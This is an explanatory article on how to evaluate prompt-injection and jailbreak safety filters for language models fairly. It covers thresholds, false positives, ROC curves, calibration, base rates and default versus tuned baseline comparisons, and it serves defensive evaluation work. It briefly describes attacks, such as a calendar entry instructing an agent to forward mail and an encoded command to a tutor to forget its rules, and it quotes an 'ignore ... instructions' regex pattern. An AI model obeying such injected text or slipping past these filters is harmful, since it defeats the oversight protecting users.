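# Comparing AI safety filters fairly: default settings, tuned thresholds and zero false-positive results

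## What does a safety filter's threshold decide, and how are its errors counted?

A safety filter screens the text going into or coming out of a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and blocks what it classifies as harmful or manipulative. Papers also call it a guardrail, guard model or detector. Many filters are small classifiers that give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag every text that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts. Most published figures for a filter's quality describe it at one threshold, so they depend on who chose that threshold, on what data and by what rule.

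### What filters screen, and for what

One filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the model's answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, puts the answer filter last so that it can still block a bad response if an attack gets past the earlier defenses. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email search or a payment service, also need a filter on what the tools return, because a stranger may have written it. Liu (2026) tested filters of this kind in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. When such a filter flags a tool output, the system drops the output or stops and asks a human, so a false alarm keeps the agent from completing the user's task. One filter in Liu's test, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's routine confirmation of a new password.

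A filter's error count depends partly on where it is placed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that adding its filter Llama Guard 3 raised false refusals by 95% when it checked inputs, 25% when it checked outputs and 102% when it checked both. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a system that applies the same scoring rule at six points, so a harmless request has up to six chances of triggering a false alarm.

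These filters mostly look for two kinds of attack. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's, such as a calendar entry containing an instruction to forward the user's mail. Jailbreaking is an attempt to bypass a model's safety training so that it produces harmful content. Sources disagree on whether the two are separate. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely cited list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) separates them and counts any query without an injection as benign, even a toxic one. Flagging a jailbreak would therefore count as a correct detection under OWASP's definition but a false positive under PromptShield's.

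Some filters have no threshold and instead apply fixed rules, typically regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "ignore", then any words, then "instructions". Unless users rewrite the rules, they get one pair of error rates and can't lower one by accepting a rise in the other. The filter for programming tutors in Maiorano (2026), *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, begins with 30 such patterns. A filter that flags only explicit matches can still flag many harmless texts, depending on its rules. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, ran a filter of 847 regular expressions over simulated coding-agent sessions that language models had generated. It flagged 77.8% of the harmless sessions because ordinary code kept matching the patterns.

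Toolkits often combine both families. *MAS-Guard* (2026) runs Meta's LlamaFirewall with a classifier that blocks at a score of 0.9 and a code scanner that uses regular expressions. The ChannelGuard rule uses a fixed list of phrases, but it measures how close each sentence is to them in meaning, so it also has a score and a threshold. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text is an attack can also produce a score. Liu used the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

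### Two errors and a curve

Suppose a scoring filter guards a programming course, and someone tests it on ten benign texts and ten attacks. The scores here are invented.

| | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Benign | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58, 0.86 |
| Attack | 0.25, 0.44, 0.52, 0.63, 0.71, 0.79, 0.88, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99 |

The benign text that scored 0.02 is a question about what a loop does. The one that scored 0.86 is a question about how prompt injection works, so it is a hard benign input, a harmless text that resembles an attack. The attack that scored 0.99 is an instruction to the tutor to forget its rules and print the finished program. The attack that scored 0.25 is the same instruction, encoded to hide it.

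A filter's default setting is the threshold and other options it is released with. Here the default threshold is 0.50. Two of the ten benign texts score at least that much (0.58 and 0.86), so the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the filter flags, is 20%. Eight of the ten attacks also reach the threshold, so the detection rate is 80% and the miss rate, which some papers call the bypass rate, is 20%. At a threshold of 0.90, the filter flags no benign texts and only three attacks, so the false-positive rate falls to 0% but the miss rate rises to 70%. Raising the threshold changes the filter's operating point, which is the pair of false-positive rate and detection rate at one setting, but not the scores it gives.

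A threshold sweep repeats the count at many thresholds. Here are five of them:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.44 | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 100% | 0% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. A threshold above 0.99 flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up one step each time the threshold passes an attack's score and right one step each time it passes a benign one. In the example, the curve moves up four steps before the question about prompt injection moves it right for the first time. At a threshold of 0, the filter flags everything, and the curve ends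 in the top right corner. Changing the threshold only moves a user to another point on this curve, so getting above it requires a better filter.

Jacob and colleagues tested Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard on their own benchmark. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the injections and flagged 2.9% of the benign texts. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered those rates to 17.0% and 1.8%. Getting the false-positive rate down to about 1% took a threshold of 0.99988, at which the filter caught 12.8% of the injections. Many of its scores are evidently near the top of the scale. A threshold therefore means little by itself, and filters can be compared by the error rates their thresholds produce, but not by the thresholds themselves, even if both are set to 0.9.

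A filter's false-positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. Liu counted false positives both per tool output and per task, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, the filter ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs, and at that rate it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

### What F1 and AUROC leave out

Papers often compress the two error rates into one figure. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate (recall, in most papers) and precision, the share of alarms that are real. In counts,

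F1 = 2 × attacks flagged / (2 × attacks flagged + benign texts flagged + attacks missed).

In the example, F1 is 16 / (16 + 2 + 2) = 0.80 at a threshold of 0.50 and 6 / (6 + 0 + 7) = 0.46 at 0.90. The best F1 is 0.86, at a threshold of 0.44. Choosing 0.44 for that reason would make it a tuned threshold, meaning one chosen on data by a stated rule. At that threshold, the filter would stop one harmless question in five.

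F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack, no matter how much harm each does in practice. It also depends on the mix of texts in the test. If the same filter keeps its threshold of 0.50 and both its rates, but is tested on 10 attacks and 9,990 benign texts, it flags 8 attacks and 1,998 benign texts, and F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.008. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the filter sorts correctly, has the opposite weakness and looks good whenever most texts are benign. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) lists a filter from the LangKit toolkit with an accuracy of 0.973 and an F1 of 0.628. It missed about a third of the attacks, and about four in ten of its alarms were false. These figures are consistent with attacks making up only about 3.5% of the test.

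AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. The example has 10 × 10 = 100 attack-benign pairs, and the attack scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

AUROC averages over the whole curve, so it may poorly reflect a filter's performance at the left edge, where the false-positive rate is low. If the benign question at 0.86 scored 0.995 instead and nothing else changed, the AUROC would fall from 0.89 to 0.85. Before the change, a threshold of 0.88 caught 40% of the attacks without a false alarm. Afterwards, no threshold would catch any attack without one. Jacob and colleagues found the same thing among released filters. Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, 0.874 against 0.765,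 but at a false-positive rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of injections and Prompt Guard 12.8%.

### When attacks are rare

The left edge of the curve matters because most traffic is harmless. If attacks are a share *p* of all inputs, *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

The share of alarms that are real is the number of attacks the filter catches divided by the total number of inputs it flags, including benign ones. Suppose a filter detects 90% of attacks, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign inputs, and the filter catches 900 of the attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 benign inputs, so 900 of 10,890 alarms are real, or 8.3%. At 0.1%, it flags 999 benign inputs, so 900 of 1,899 alarms are real, or 47.4%. Improving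 detection would help far less. If the filter caught every attack but kept the 1% false-positive rate, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real.

Security researchers call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists the fallacy among ten common pitfalls and gives the example of a detector that finds 99% of attacks at 1% false positives. The detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but with one attack per 100 benign inputs, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects.

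Tests of filters seldom resemble such traffic. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets (in Maiorano's tutor benchmark the share is 77%). They also applied the formula to their own detectors. One had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alarms would be real at an attack rate of 2%, and only 0.4% at a rate of 0.1%. The share of real alarms also depended on the choice of benign sessions, because the detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones and 38.7% of hard ones. At the 2% attack rate, the share ranged from 3.9% if all the benign sessions were hard to 11.7% if none were.

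Felicia and colleagues made a similar projection for two of their filters, assuming that 8.1% of sessions misbehave. One filter, a language model acting as judge, had 95.4% detection and 5.6% false positives, so 60% of its alarms would be real. For the filter of 847 rules, the share would be 8.9%, compared with slightly more than half on their balanced test.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If it sends a case to an analyst, the share of alarms that are real determines how much of the analyst's time is wasted. If the filter blocks requests on its own, the false-positive rate affects harmless users directly, and a 1% rate means that one in a hundred harmless requests is blocked, however rare attacks are. A lower false-positive rate isn't always worth the additional missed attacks, since a single missed attack on a payment system may do more harm than blocking many harmless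 questions. Whoever runs the filter has to make that trade-off at a specific operating point, which a test that reports only F1 or AUROC doesn't provide.

Someone comparing several filters has to choose a threshold for each. They can run every filter at its default setting, or tune each one on a calibration set (data used to choose thresholds) and report the results on a separate test set. In a matched comparison, they tune every filter to the same false-positive rate and then compare detection rates. The choice of thresholds can change the outcome of the comparison. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), checking the input and selectively reviewing answers had only a small advantage over checking the input alone once both methods refused benign requests equally often, and the advantage was not consistent on held-out data.

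A false-positive count of zero might come from a cautious design, or from a test with too few benign inputs or too easy ones. The invented filter had no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, but the test included only ten benign texts, far too few to tell a rate of zero from a rate of several percent. Maiorano's tutor filter blocked none of 111 benign queries and let 46% of the attacks through.

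## Why do out-of-the-box settings differ from tuned ones?

A filter's developer chooses the default threshold without knowing which texts users will screen, how many will be attacks or how serious a mistake will be. Someone who tunes the threshold on their own data knows at least some of this and may choose a value far from the default. PIDS-Bench, a benchmark of prompt-injection filters, reports tuned thresholds of 0.002 and 0.986, and Maiorano's tutor benchmark reports one near 0.03.

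### Where defaults come from

The usual default threshold of 0.5 is a convention. A classifier with two classes gives each text a probability of being benign and a probability of being an attack. The two add up to 1, so picking the more likely class is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. The sample code in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation page for Prompt Guard's second version, works this way. The first version had three classes (benign, injection and jailbreak), so picking the most likely one can give a different result from applying a 0.5 threshold to the combined attack probability. A text with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would count as benign, although its two attack classes add up to 0.60.

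Other developers publish different thresholds, most of them round numbers. Mend's *Prompt Injection*, Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) and Coralogix's documentation each give a default. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* and F5's *Prompt Guard*, a guide to running Meta's filter in a gateway, each show a threshold in an example, and many users will presumably copy it.

| Documentation | Threshold | Status |
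|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 0.5 | Usage example |
| Mend | 0.6 | Default |
| Coralogix | 0.7 | Default |
| Guardrails AI | 0.8 | Default |
| F5 | 0.95 | Configuration example |

A higher number in this table doesn't mean a more lenient filter, because the filters produce their scores in different ways. Mend's score is the probability that a small local classifier assigns to the injection class. Guardrails AI's validator prompts a second language model for a score between 0 and 1.

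Some defaults are already tuned thresholds, but the developer tuned them on their own labelled texts. They may choose the threshold with the best F1, or one that keeps false positives under a limit. For example, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version of Meta's filter retrained for systems that retrieve documents, has a default threshold of 0.9808. Its developer chose that value to keep false positives at or below 2% on development data, and warns that the rate may be higher on data unlike the training set.

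Commercial filters often replace a numeric threshold with a few named levels. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* (formerly Lakera) has four, from L1 ("Lenient") to L4 ("Paranoid"), and defaults to L4. NeuralTrust has three presets and defaults to "Balanced". Comparing the two products at their defaults would therefore set one vendor's strictest level against the other's middle one.

Products also name their settings differently, and their scales run in different directions. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025 comparison by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that cloud platforms commonly called their strictest level "Low", for low tolerance of risk. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* uses a score from 1 to 99, where low values mean an attack. Its suggested rules block scores below 20 for few false alarms, below 30 for most applications and below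 50 for strict protection. An evaluator who set every product to "high" would make some of them strict and others lenient.

A filter's level can also set either how confident the detector must be or how severe the content must be. Check Point's levels set how confident the detector must be before it flags a text, regardless of the threat's severity. The platforms that Unit 42 tested use a severity scale, where the strictest level blocks even mildly harmful content. Changing a severity level changes what counts as harmful, so the test needs labels that match the level.

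Some developers release a strict and a permissive version of the same filter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters, including both versions of NVIDIA's Aegis. The strict version, called Defensive, had the higher detection rate and the higher F1 in all twelve subject areas. On financial content, it detected 60.9% of unsafe texts, compared with 32.0% for the Permissive version. These results don't make it the better filter for every use, because the benchmark pairs unsafe texts with safe counterparts, and false alarms lower F1 far less on such an even mix than they would on ordinary traffic.

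Some filters block nothing by default. Mend's detector has enforcement off by default, so a detection doesn't stop the request. The guardrail in Cisco's documentation is disabled at first, and once a user enables it, its default mode only records what it would have blocked. Anyone who tested these products as released and counted blocked requests would find no false positives and no detections.

### Costs, rarity and the best threshold

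Suppose a filter's score *s* is calibrated, meaning that among all texts with a score of 0.7, 70% are attacks, and likewise for every other score. Let *c*_FP be the cost of a false alarm and *c*_FN the cost of a missed attack. Blocking a text with score *s* costs (1 − *s*) × *c*_FP on average, because the text is benign with probability 1 − *s*. Letting it through costs *s* × *c*_FN on average. Blocking is cheaper when

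*s* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed attack is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. By the same formula, a default of 0.8 on calibrated scores suits a user who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed attack, and a threshold of 0.95 suits one who considers it 19 times as bad. Few people who run a filter against attacks would say that false alarms are so much worse than missed attacks, so the high thresholds in use need another explanation.

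One explanation is that attacks are rarer in use than in training. Jacob and colleagues, for example, trained their own PromptShield filter on roughly 10,000 benign texts and 10,000 attacks. A classifier trained on such a balanced set learns how much likelier a text is among attacks than among benign texts, and it reports the answer as if half of all texts were attacks. Its scores need correcting when the mix changes. Bayes' rule does this with odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a benign text:

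odds in use = *s* / (1 − *s*) × (odds of an attack in use) / (odds of an attack in training).

With balanced training data, the training odds are 1 to 1. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the odds in use are 1 to 999. A text with a score of 0.5 has score odds of 1 to 1, so its corrected odds are 1 to 999, or a 0.1% chance of being an attack. To have even corrected odds, a text needs score odds of 999 to 1, which is a score of 0.999.

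At this attack rate, blocking is the better choice when the score odds exceed 999 × *c*_FP / *c*_FN, which multiplies the odds against an attack by how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed attack. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the score odds must exceed 9.99, so the threshold is about 0.91. The threshold drops to 0.5 only if a missed attack is 999 times as bad. A user could reasonably choose that ratio for a payment system, but it would be hard to justify for a homework assistant.

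The shift goes the other way on test sets made up mostly of attacks. In a test where 77% of the texts are attacks, as in the tutor benchmark, a text that the same filter scores at 0.23 is as likely to be an attack as not. A threshold tuned on such a set will usually be too low for ordinary traffic, even if the tuning was flawless.

Tuning for the best F1 implicitly weights false alarms against missed attacks in a ratio that nobody chose. F1 is twice the number of attacks flagged, divided by the sum of the number of texts flagged and the number of attacks in the set. Flagging one more text with a calibrated score *s* adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if *s* is more than half the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the best F1, and never more than 0.5. In the invented example of ten benign texts and ten attacks, the best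 F1 was 0.86, and half of that is 0.43, close to the F1-maximising threshold of 0.44. A weaker filter has a lower best F1, so tuning for F1 makes it flag texts on weaker evidence, however much false alarms harm its users.

The correction for rarity assumes that only the proportions of attacks and benign texts change, while the texts stay the same. A filter that moves from general chat to a security course will receive many more hard benign inputs, which the formula can't account for.

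### How well calibrated are real filters?

All of these results depend on calibrated scores, which filters seldom produce. Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the probabilities behind filters such as Llama Guard can be read as calibrated chances of harm. The derivation therefore shows which direction to move a threshold, but not how far.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of texts in each. An ECE of 0.10 means that the stated confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

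In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), two retrained variants of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had errors of 0.23 and 0.25 on the BeaverTails safety benchmark. The paper's main training method reduced the error of Llama Guard models by 35–40%. IBM's Granite Guardian models were fairly well calibrated from the start, so one correction won't work for every family of filters.

Accurate filters can be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the strongest classifiers in its test but finds their confidence less reliable. Qwen3Guard gave wrong answers with more than 90% confidence at a substantially higher rate than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own filter. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875, but its developers ran the comparison, so the results deserve some caution. Confident errors are especially hard to fix by tuning, because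 a benign text with a score of 0.99 stays blocked until the threshold passes 0.99, and by then many attacks may get through.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares filters for images and text and includes an extreme case, a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its scores were practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changes almost nothing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. A version that gave only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%.

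Temperature scaling, a simple correction that *UniGuard* (2026) uses as a baseline, reduced that error to 1.5%. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a number *T*, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same because the more likely class doesn't change, but decisions at other thresholds can change. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the text before the correction and pass it afterwards. The ROC curve stays the same because the texts are still ranked in the same order. Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret and to set in advance, but it doesn't help the filter tell attacks from benign texts.

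### Prompt Guard at its default and beyond

Prompt Guard shows how much a default setting can matter. *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's 2024 documentation for the first version, advises users to raise the threshold or retrain the filter if a false-positive rate of 3–5% is too high. Jacob and colleagues measured the filter at three operating points, which show how many more attacks it misses as the threshold rises. The last column below adds the share of alarms that would be real if one in 1,000 inputs were an attack.

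| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 2.91% | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.80% | 17.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.99988 | 1.03% | 12.8% | 1.2% |

The filter lost almost half its detections when false positives were held to about 1%, and even then only about one alarm in 80 would be real. Jacob and colleagues also tried a false-positive target of 0.1%. At that setting, the filter caught 9.4% of the attacks, and about 9% of its alarms would be real.

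The table also shows that the scores were not calibrated for an even mix of attacks and benign texts. If they had been, at least 99.9% of the texts scoring above 0.999 in such a mix would be attacks. The measured rates, 17.0% of attacks and 1.80% of benign texts, imply only 90%. Someone who set the threshold at 0.999 because of the derivation would have been right to raise it, but would have needed to raise it much further.

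These results are for an early filter, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to switch to the newer version. Meta trained that version with an added penalty meant to reduce false positives on unfamiliar texts. On Meta's private benchmark, at a 1% false-positive rate, the first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% of the attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.987. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%.

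In an independent test, Liu confirmed much of the improvement, though with lower numbers. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives on AgentDojo, on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and on BIPIA, where attacks are hidden in emails, tables and code.

| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
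| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |

On BIPIA, the first version of the filter did better than both new ones. The first version needed a threshold above the default of 0.5 in the test by Jacob and colleagues, but a user who accepts 1% false positives can set a lower one for the new versions on τ-bench's traffic. At 0.5, neither new version flagged any of the benchmark's 1,533 harmless tool outputs.

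### Settings other than the threshold

Two evaluators can run the same filter at the same threshold and still test different things if they calculate the score differently. The first Prompt Guard had two attack classes, injection and jailbreak. Meta recommended scoring users' own messages by the jailbreak probability alone. For third-party text, such as web pages and tool outputs, it recommended adding the two probabilities, because that text should not contain commands.

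Liu used the sum of the injection and jailbreak scores, and at the default threshold the filter flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Jacob and colleagues found that the filter classified even "hello!" as an injection. After contacting its developers, they counted only the jailbreak class and measured 12.8% detection at a false-positive rate of about 1.0%. Meta had reported 71.4% detection at 1.0% false positives on an injection test, but it had counted both classes, so the gap reflects a different output rule as well as different data. Prompt Guard 2 has only one attack class because Meta dropped the injection label, which had proved too broad to be useful.

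The format of the input also affects results. Some filters expect text inside a template or with a marker that declares its source. Sheltron, a small filter released in 2026, accepts a source marker. At its default threshold, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs when Liu labelled them "other", but only 10.6% when Liu labelled them as tool results. On τ-bench, the same change of label cut the share from 85.6% to 4.4%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records, so that PIGuard received only the values, cut its false positives from 20.0% to 6.7% and left detection almost unchanged.

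Neither change made a weak filter effective at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks without the field names, and Sheltron did worse with the correct marker (20.1%) than with the generic one (30.3%). Following the documented input format doesn't necessarily give a filter's best setting, though ignoring it can make the filter's default look far worse than it is.

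Most filters also have a limit on how much text they can read at once, between 512 and 2,048 tokens (word fragments) in Liu's study. If the software cuts off the rest, the filter can't detect an attack there at any threshold. The developer of the GEOInjection filter tells users to shorten long documents by cutting from the beginning, because some attacks are at the end. The documented settings of Prismor, a filter built on a language model, shorten the whole prompt, including its template, to 512 tokens. With long inputs, this cuts off the part that tells the model to answer, so Liu shortened only the text being checked.

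The alternative is to split long texts into segments and flag the text if any segment reaches the threshold. Meta recommends splitting for Prompt Guard, and Liu took the highest score among the segments. This protects against hidden attacks but adds opportunities for false alarms. If each segment has a false-positive rate *F* and the errors are independent, a harmless text of *k* segments has a false-positive rate of

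1 − (1 − *F*)^*k*.

With *F* = 1% and ten segments, the chance of at least one false positive in a document is 9.6% if errors are independent. Errors within one document probably aren't independent, so the real increase should be smaller. Even so, a threshold tuned on short prompts will tend to be too low for long documents.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count malformed answers. PromptShield's larger versions are language models that should answer with a single 1 or 0, and Jacob and colleagues counted anything else as benign. Counting such answers as attacks would be safer in some uses and would change both error rates, even with the same threshold.

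### Services that return no score

Many commercial filters return only a decision, not a score. *Lakera Guard* describes an interface that reports whether a message was flagged and which detectors ran. Kang and colleagues named Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail among the services without scores, so they compared all 19 filters by their yes-or-no decisions and left out measures that need a score. This treats all the filters alike, but it ignores the scores that the other filters do return and compares the filters at whatever operating points their settings produce.

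Unit 42 turned every filter on three unnamed cloud platforms to its strictest setting. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had already worked against some model. The results for the input filters were:

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

How strict the strictest setting was varied widely between platforms. Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, and 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms were mathematics questions. Most users would prefer Platform 2 to Platform 3. Platforms 1 and 2 are harder to rank, because Platform 1 had fewer false alarms but missed far more attacks. The results also don't show how Platform 3 would perform at a milder setting, where it might catch almost as many attacks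 with far fewer false alarms.

An evaluator can learn more by running the same texts through every level a service offers. Check Point's four levels would give four operating points, which amounts to a coarse threshold sweep. To compare the service with a filter that does return scores, the evaluator can tune that filter to match the service's false-positive rate at one level.

An evaluator can also calculate a service's detection rate at a false-positive target between two of its levels. Suppose one level has 0.5% false positives and 80% detection, and the next has 2% and 90%. Sending a random third of the inputs to the stricter level and the rest to the milder one would give 1% false positives and 83.3% detection. This is a fair figure for the service at 1%, though nobody would want to run a product that way. If even the mildest level has a false-positive rate above the target, the evaluator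 can't make a matched comparison at that target and should report the service's actual operating points.

Even a service that shows its scores may be hard to tune from live traffic. Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that logs prompts scoring below 40 without blocking them, then reviewing the log and adjusting the threshold before turning on blocking. The log includes false alarms but not an attack that scores 60, so the user needs a separate set of known attacks to estimate the miss rate.

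Hosted services also change without a new version number. Check Point updates its detectors daily, so the same level may have different error rates next month. An evaluator should run all the filters within a short period, record the dates and every detector's level, and keep each decision. Unit 42 gave a cutoff date of March 10, 2025, for its tests but withheld the platforms' names, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on current versions.

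## Which settings should the baselines get in a comparison?

A paper that proposes a new filter usually compares it with existing ones, called baselines, and each baseline needs a setting. An evaluator can leave every filter at its default, tune them all by the same rule on the same data, set them all to the same false-positive rate, or compare whole curves without choosing a threshold. These methods measure different things, and the ranking of the filters can change with the method. In the tutor benchmark, the proposed filter beats Prompt Guard 2 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and loses to it at 0.05, although neither filter flags a harmless question at either setting.

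### Four policies

A comparison at default settings shows what users get if they install each filter and change nothing. It also leaves the evaluator little room to favour one filter, because the developers have already chosen the settings. If filter A misses fewer attacks and blocks fewer harmless texts than filter B, someone who never changes settings should prefer A, as long as the test resembles their traffic.

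Comparing filters at their default thresholds is misleading when each filter is better on one of the two error rates. Suppose two companies sell the invented filter from the earlier example, one with a default threshold of 0.50 and the other with 0.90. At those defaults, the same classifier would have detection rates of 80% and 30%. For the same reason, the ranking of real filters can reverse when their thresholds change. In Liu's test, JasperLS flagged 78.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs at its default threshold and PIGuard flagged 29.5%, but when both were set to 1% false positives, JasperLS caught 23.4% of the attacks and PIGuard only 2.1%.

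Tuning every filter by one rule on one calibration set imitates an operator who tunes filters on labelled texts from their own application. It supports claims such as "with these 500 labelled queries and a limit of 1% false positives, A misses fewer attacks than B". The rule matters as much as the data, because tuning for the best F1 can leave one filter with 1% false positives and another with 10%, which makes their detection rates hard to compare. Setting a limit on false positives avoids much of this problem, though on new data the filters' false-positive rates may differ from the limit by different amounts.

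A tuning rule applied to every filter covers only the settings they share, usually the threshold. But developers tune a regular-expression filter by rewriting its patterns, which they can do any number of times. Researchers may therefore tune every baseline by a strict procedure while adjusting their own filter for months without recording the changes.

A matched comparison removes the difference in false positives. Each filter should get the lowest threshold that stays within the target false-positive rate, because many thresholds can give the same rate and the lowest catches the most attacks. If one filter has no threshold, the evaluator can set the others to match its false-positive rate. An evaluator who has only a competitor's published results can set their own filter to match the competitor's rate, as *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) does.

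Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate shows which is better for users who accept that rate, but the answer may be different for other users. Suppose filter A catches 60% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate and 70% at 5%, while filter B catches 30% and 90% at the same two rates. Filter A is better at 0.1% and filter B at 5%, so an author who picks the rate after seeing these figures can choose which filter wins.

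Two filters can also have similar false-positive rates on average but different rates on each kind of text. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tests filters against texts that someone has edited to rank higher in AI-generated search answers. It set a scoring judge to flag at most 5% of the unedited texts, averaged over five datasets, and compared it with a keyword filter that has no threshold. On average, the judge flagged 4.8% of the unedited texts and the keyword filter 5.6%. On the STSData dataset, the judge flagged 16.7% and the keyword filter none. On C-SEO Bench, which includes web, news and debate texts, the judge flagged none and the keyword filter 20%. For someone who screens news articles, the two filters have very different false-positive rates.

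Comparing whole ROC curves doesn't require a target operating point. If A's curve is above B's at every false-positive rate, A is the better filter for any user with similar traffic, however they weigh false alarms against missed attacks. If the curves cross, which filter is better depends on the false-positive rate, and AUROC hides this by averaging over all rates. A curve also doesn't show how hard it is to find a good threshold in advance. A filter that doesn't output scores has no curve, but an evaluator can plot its operating point and check whether another filter's curve passes above it.

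An evaluator can report results under more than one policy. Once a filter has scored the test texts, the evaluator can use the same scores to calculate results at the default threshold, at a matched rate and along the whole curve, with almost no extra work. Only the common tuning rule needs additional data.

### Unequal tuning

Many comparisons test a filter developed on the same kind of data as the benchmark against baselines at their default settings. The measured gap then reflects both the quality of the filter's design and the benefit of having seen similar texts. A baseline might close part or all of the gap with a new threshold or some retraining on the same data.

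Comparing a tuned specialised filter with a general one at its default setting shows whether building the specialised filter is worthwhile, but not whether its design is better. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tuned their own filters on validation data but left outside ones at a threshold of 0.5, so they compared error rates only within each group.

Keeping the test set separate doesn't remove the advantage if the author created both the filter and the data. An author who lists six kinds of attack, writes patterns for them and then generates test queries from the same list has given the filter information that no baseline had. The author's definition of an attack can also favor the filter. In a programming tutor, "just give me the exact code to copy" is an attempt to get around the lesson, but in most other products it is an ordinary request, so a general filter is unlikely to flag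 it at any threshold.

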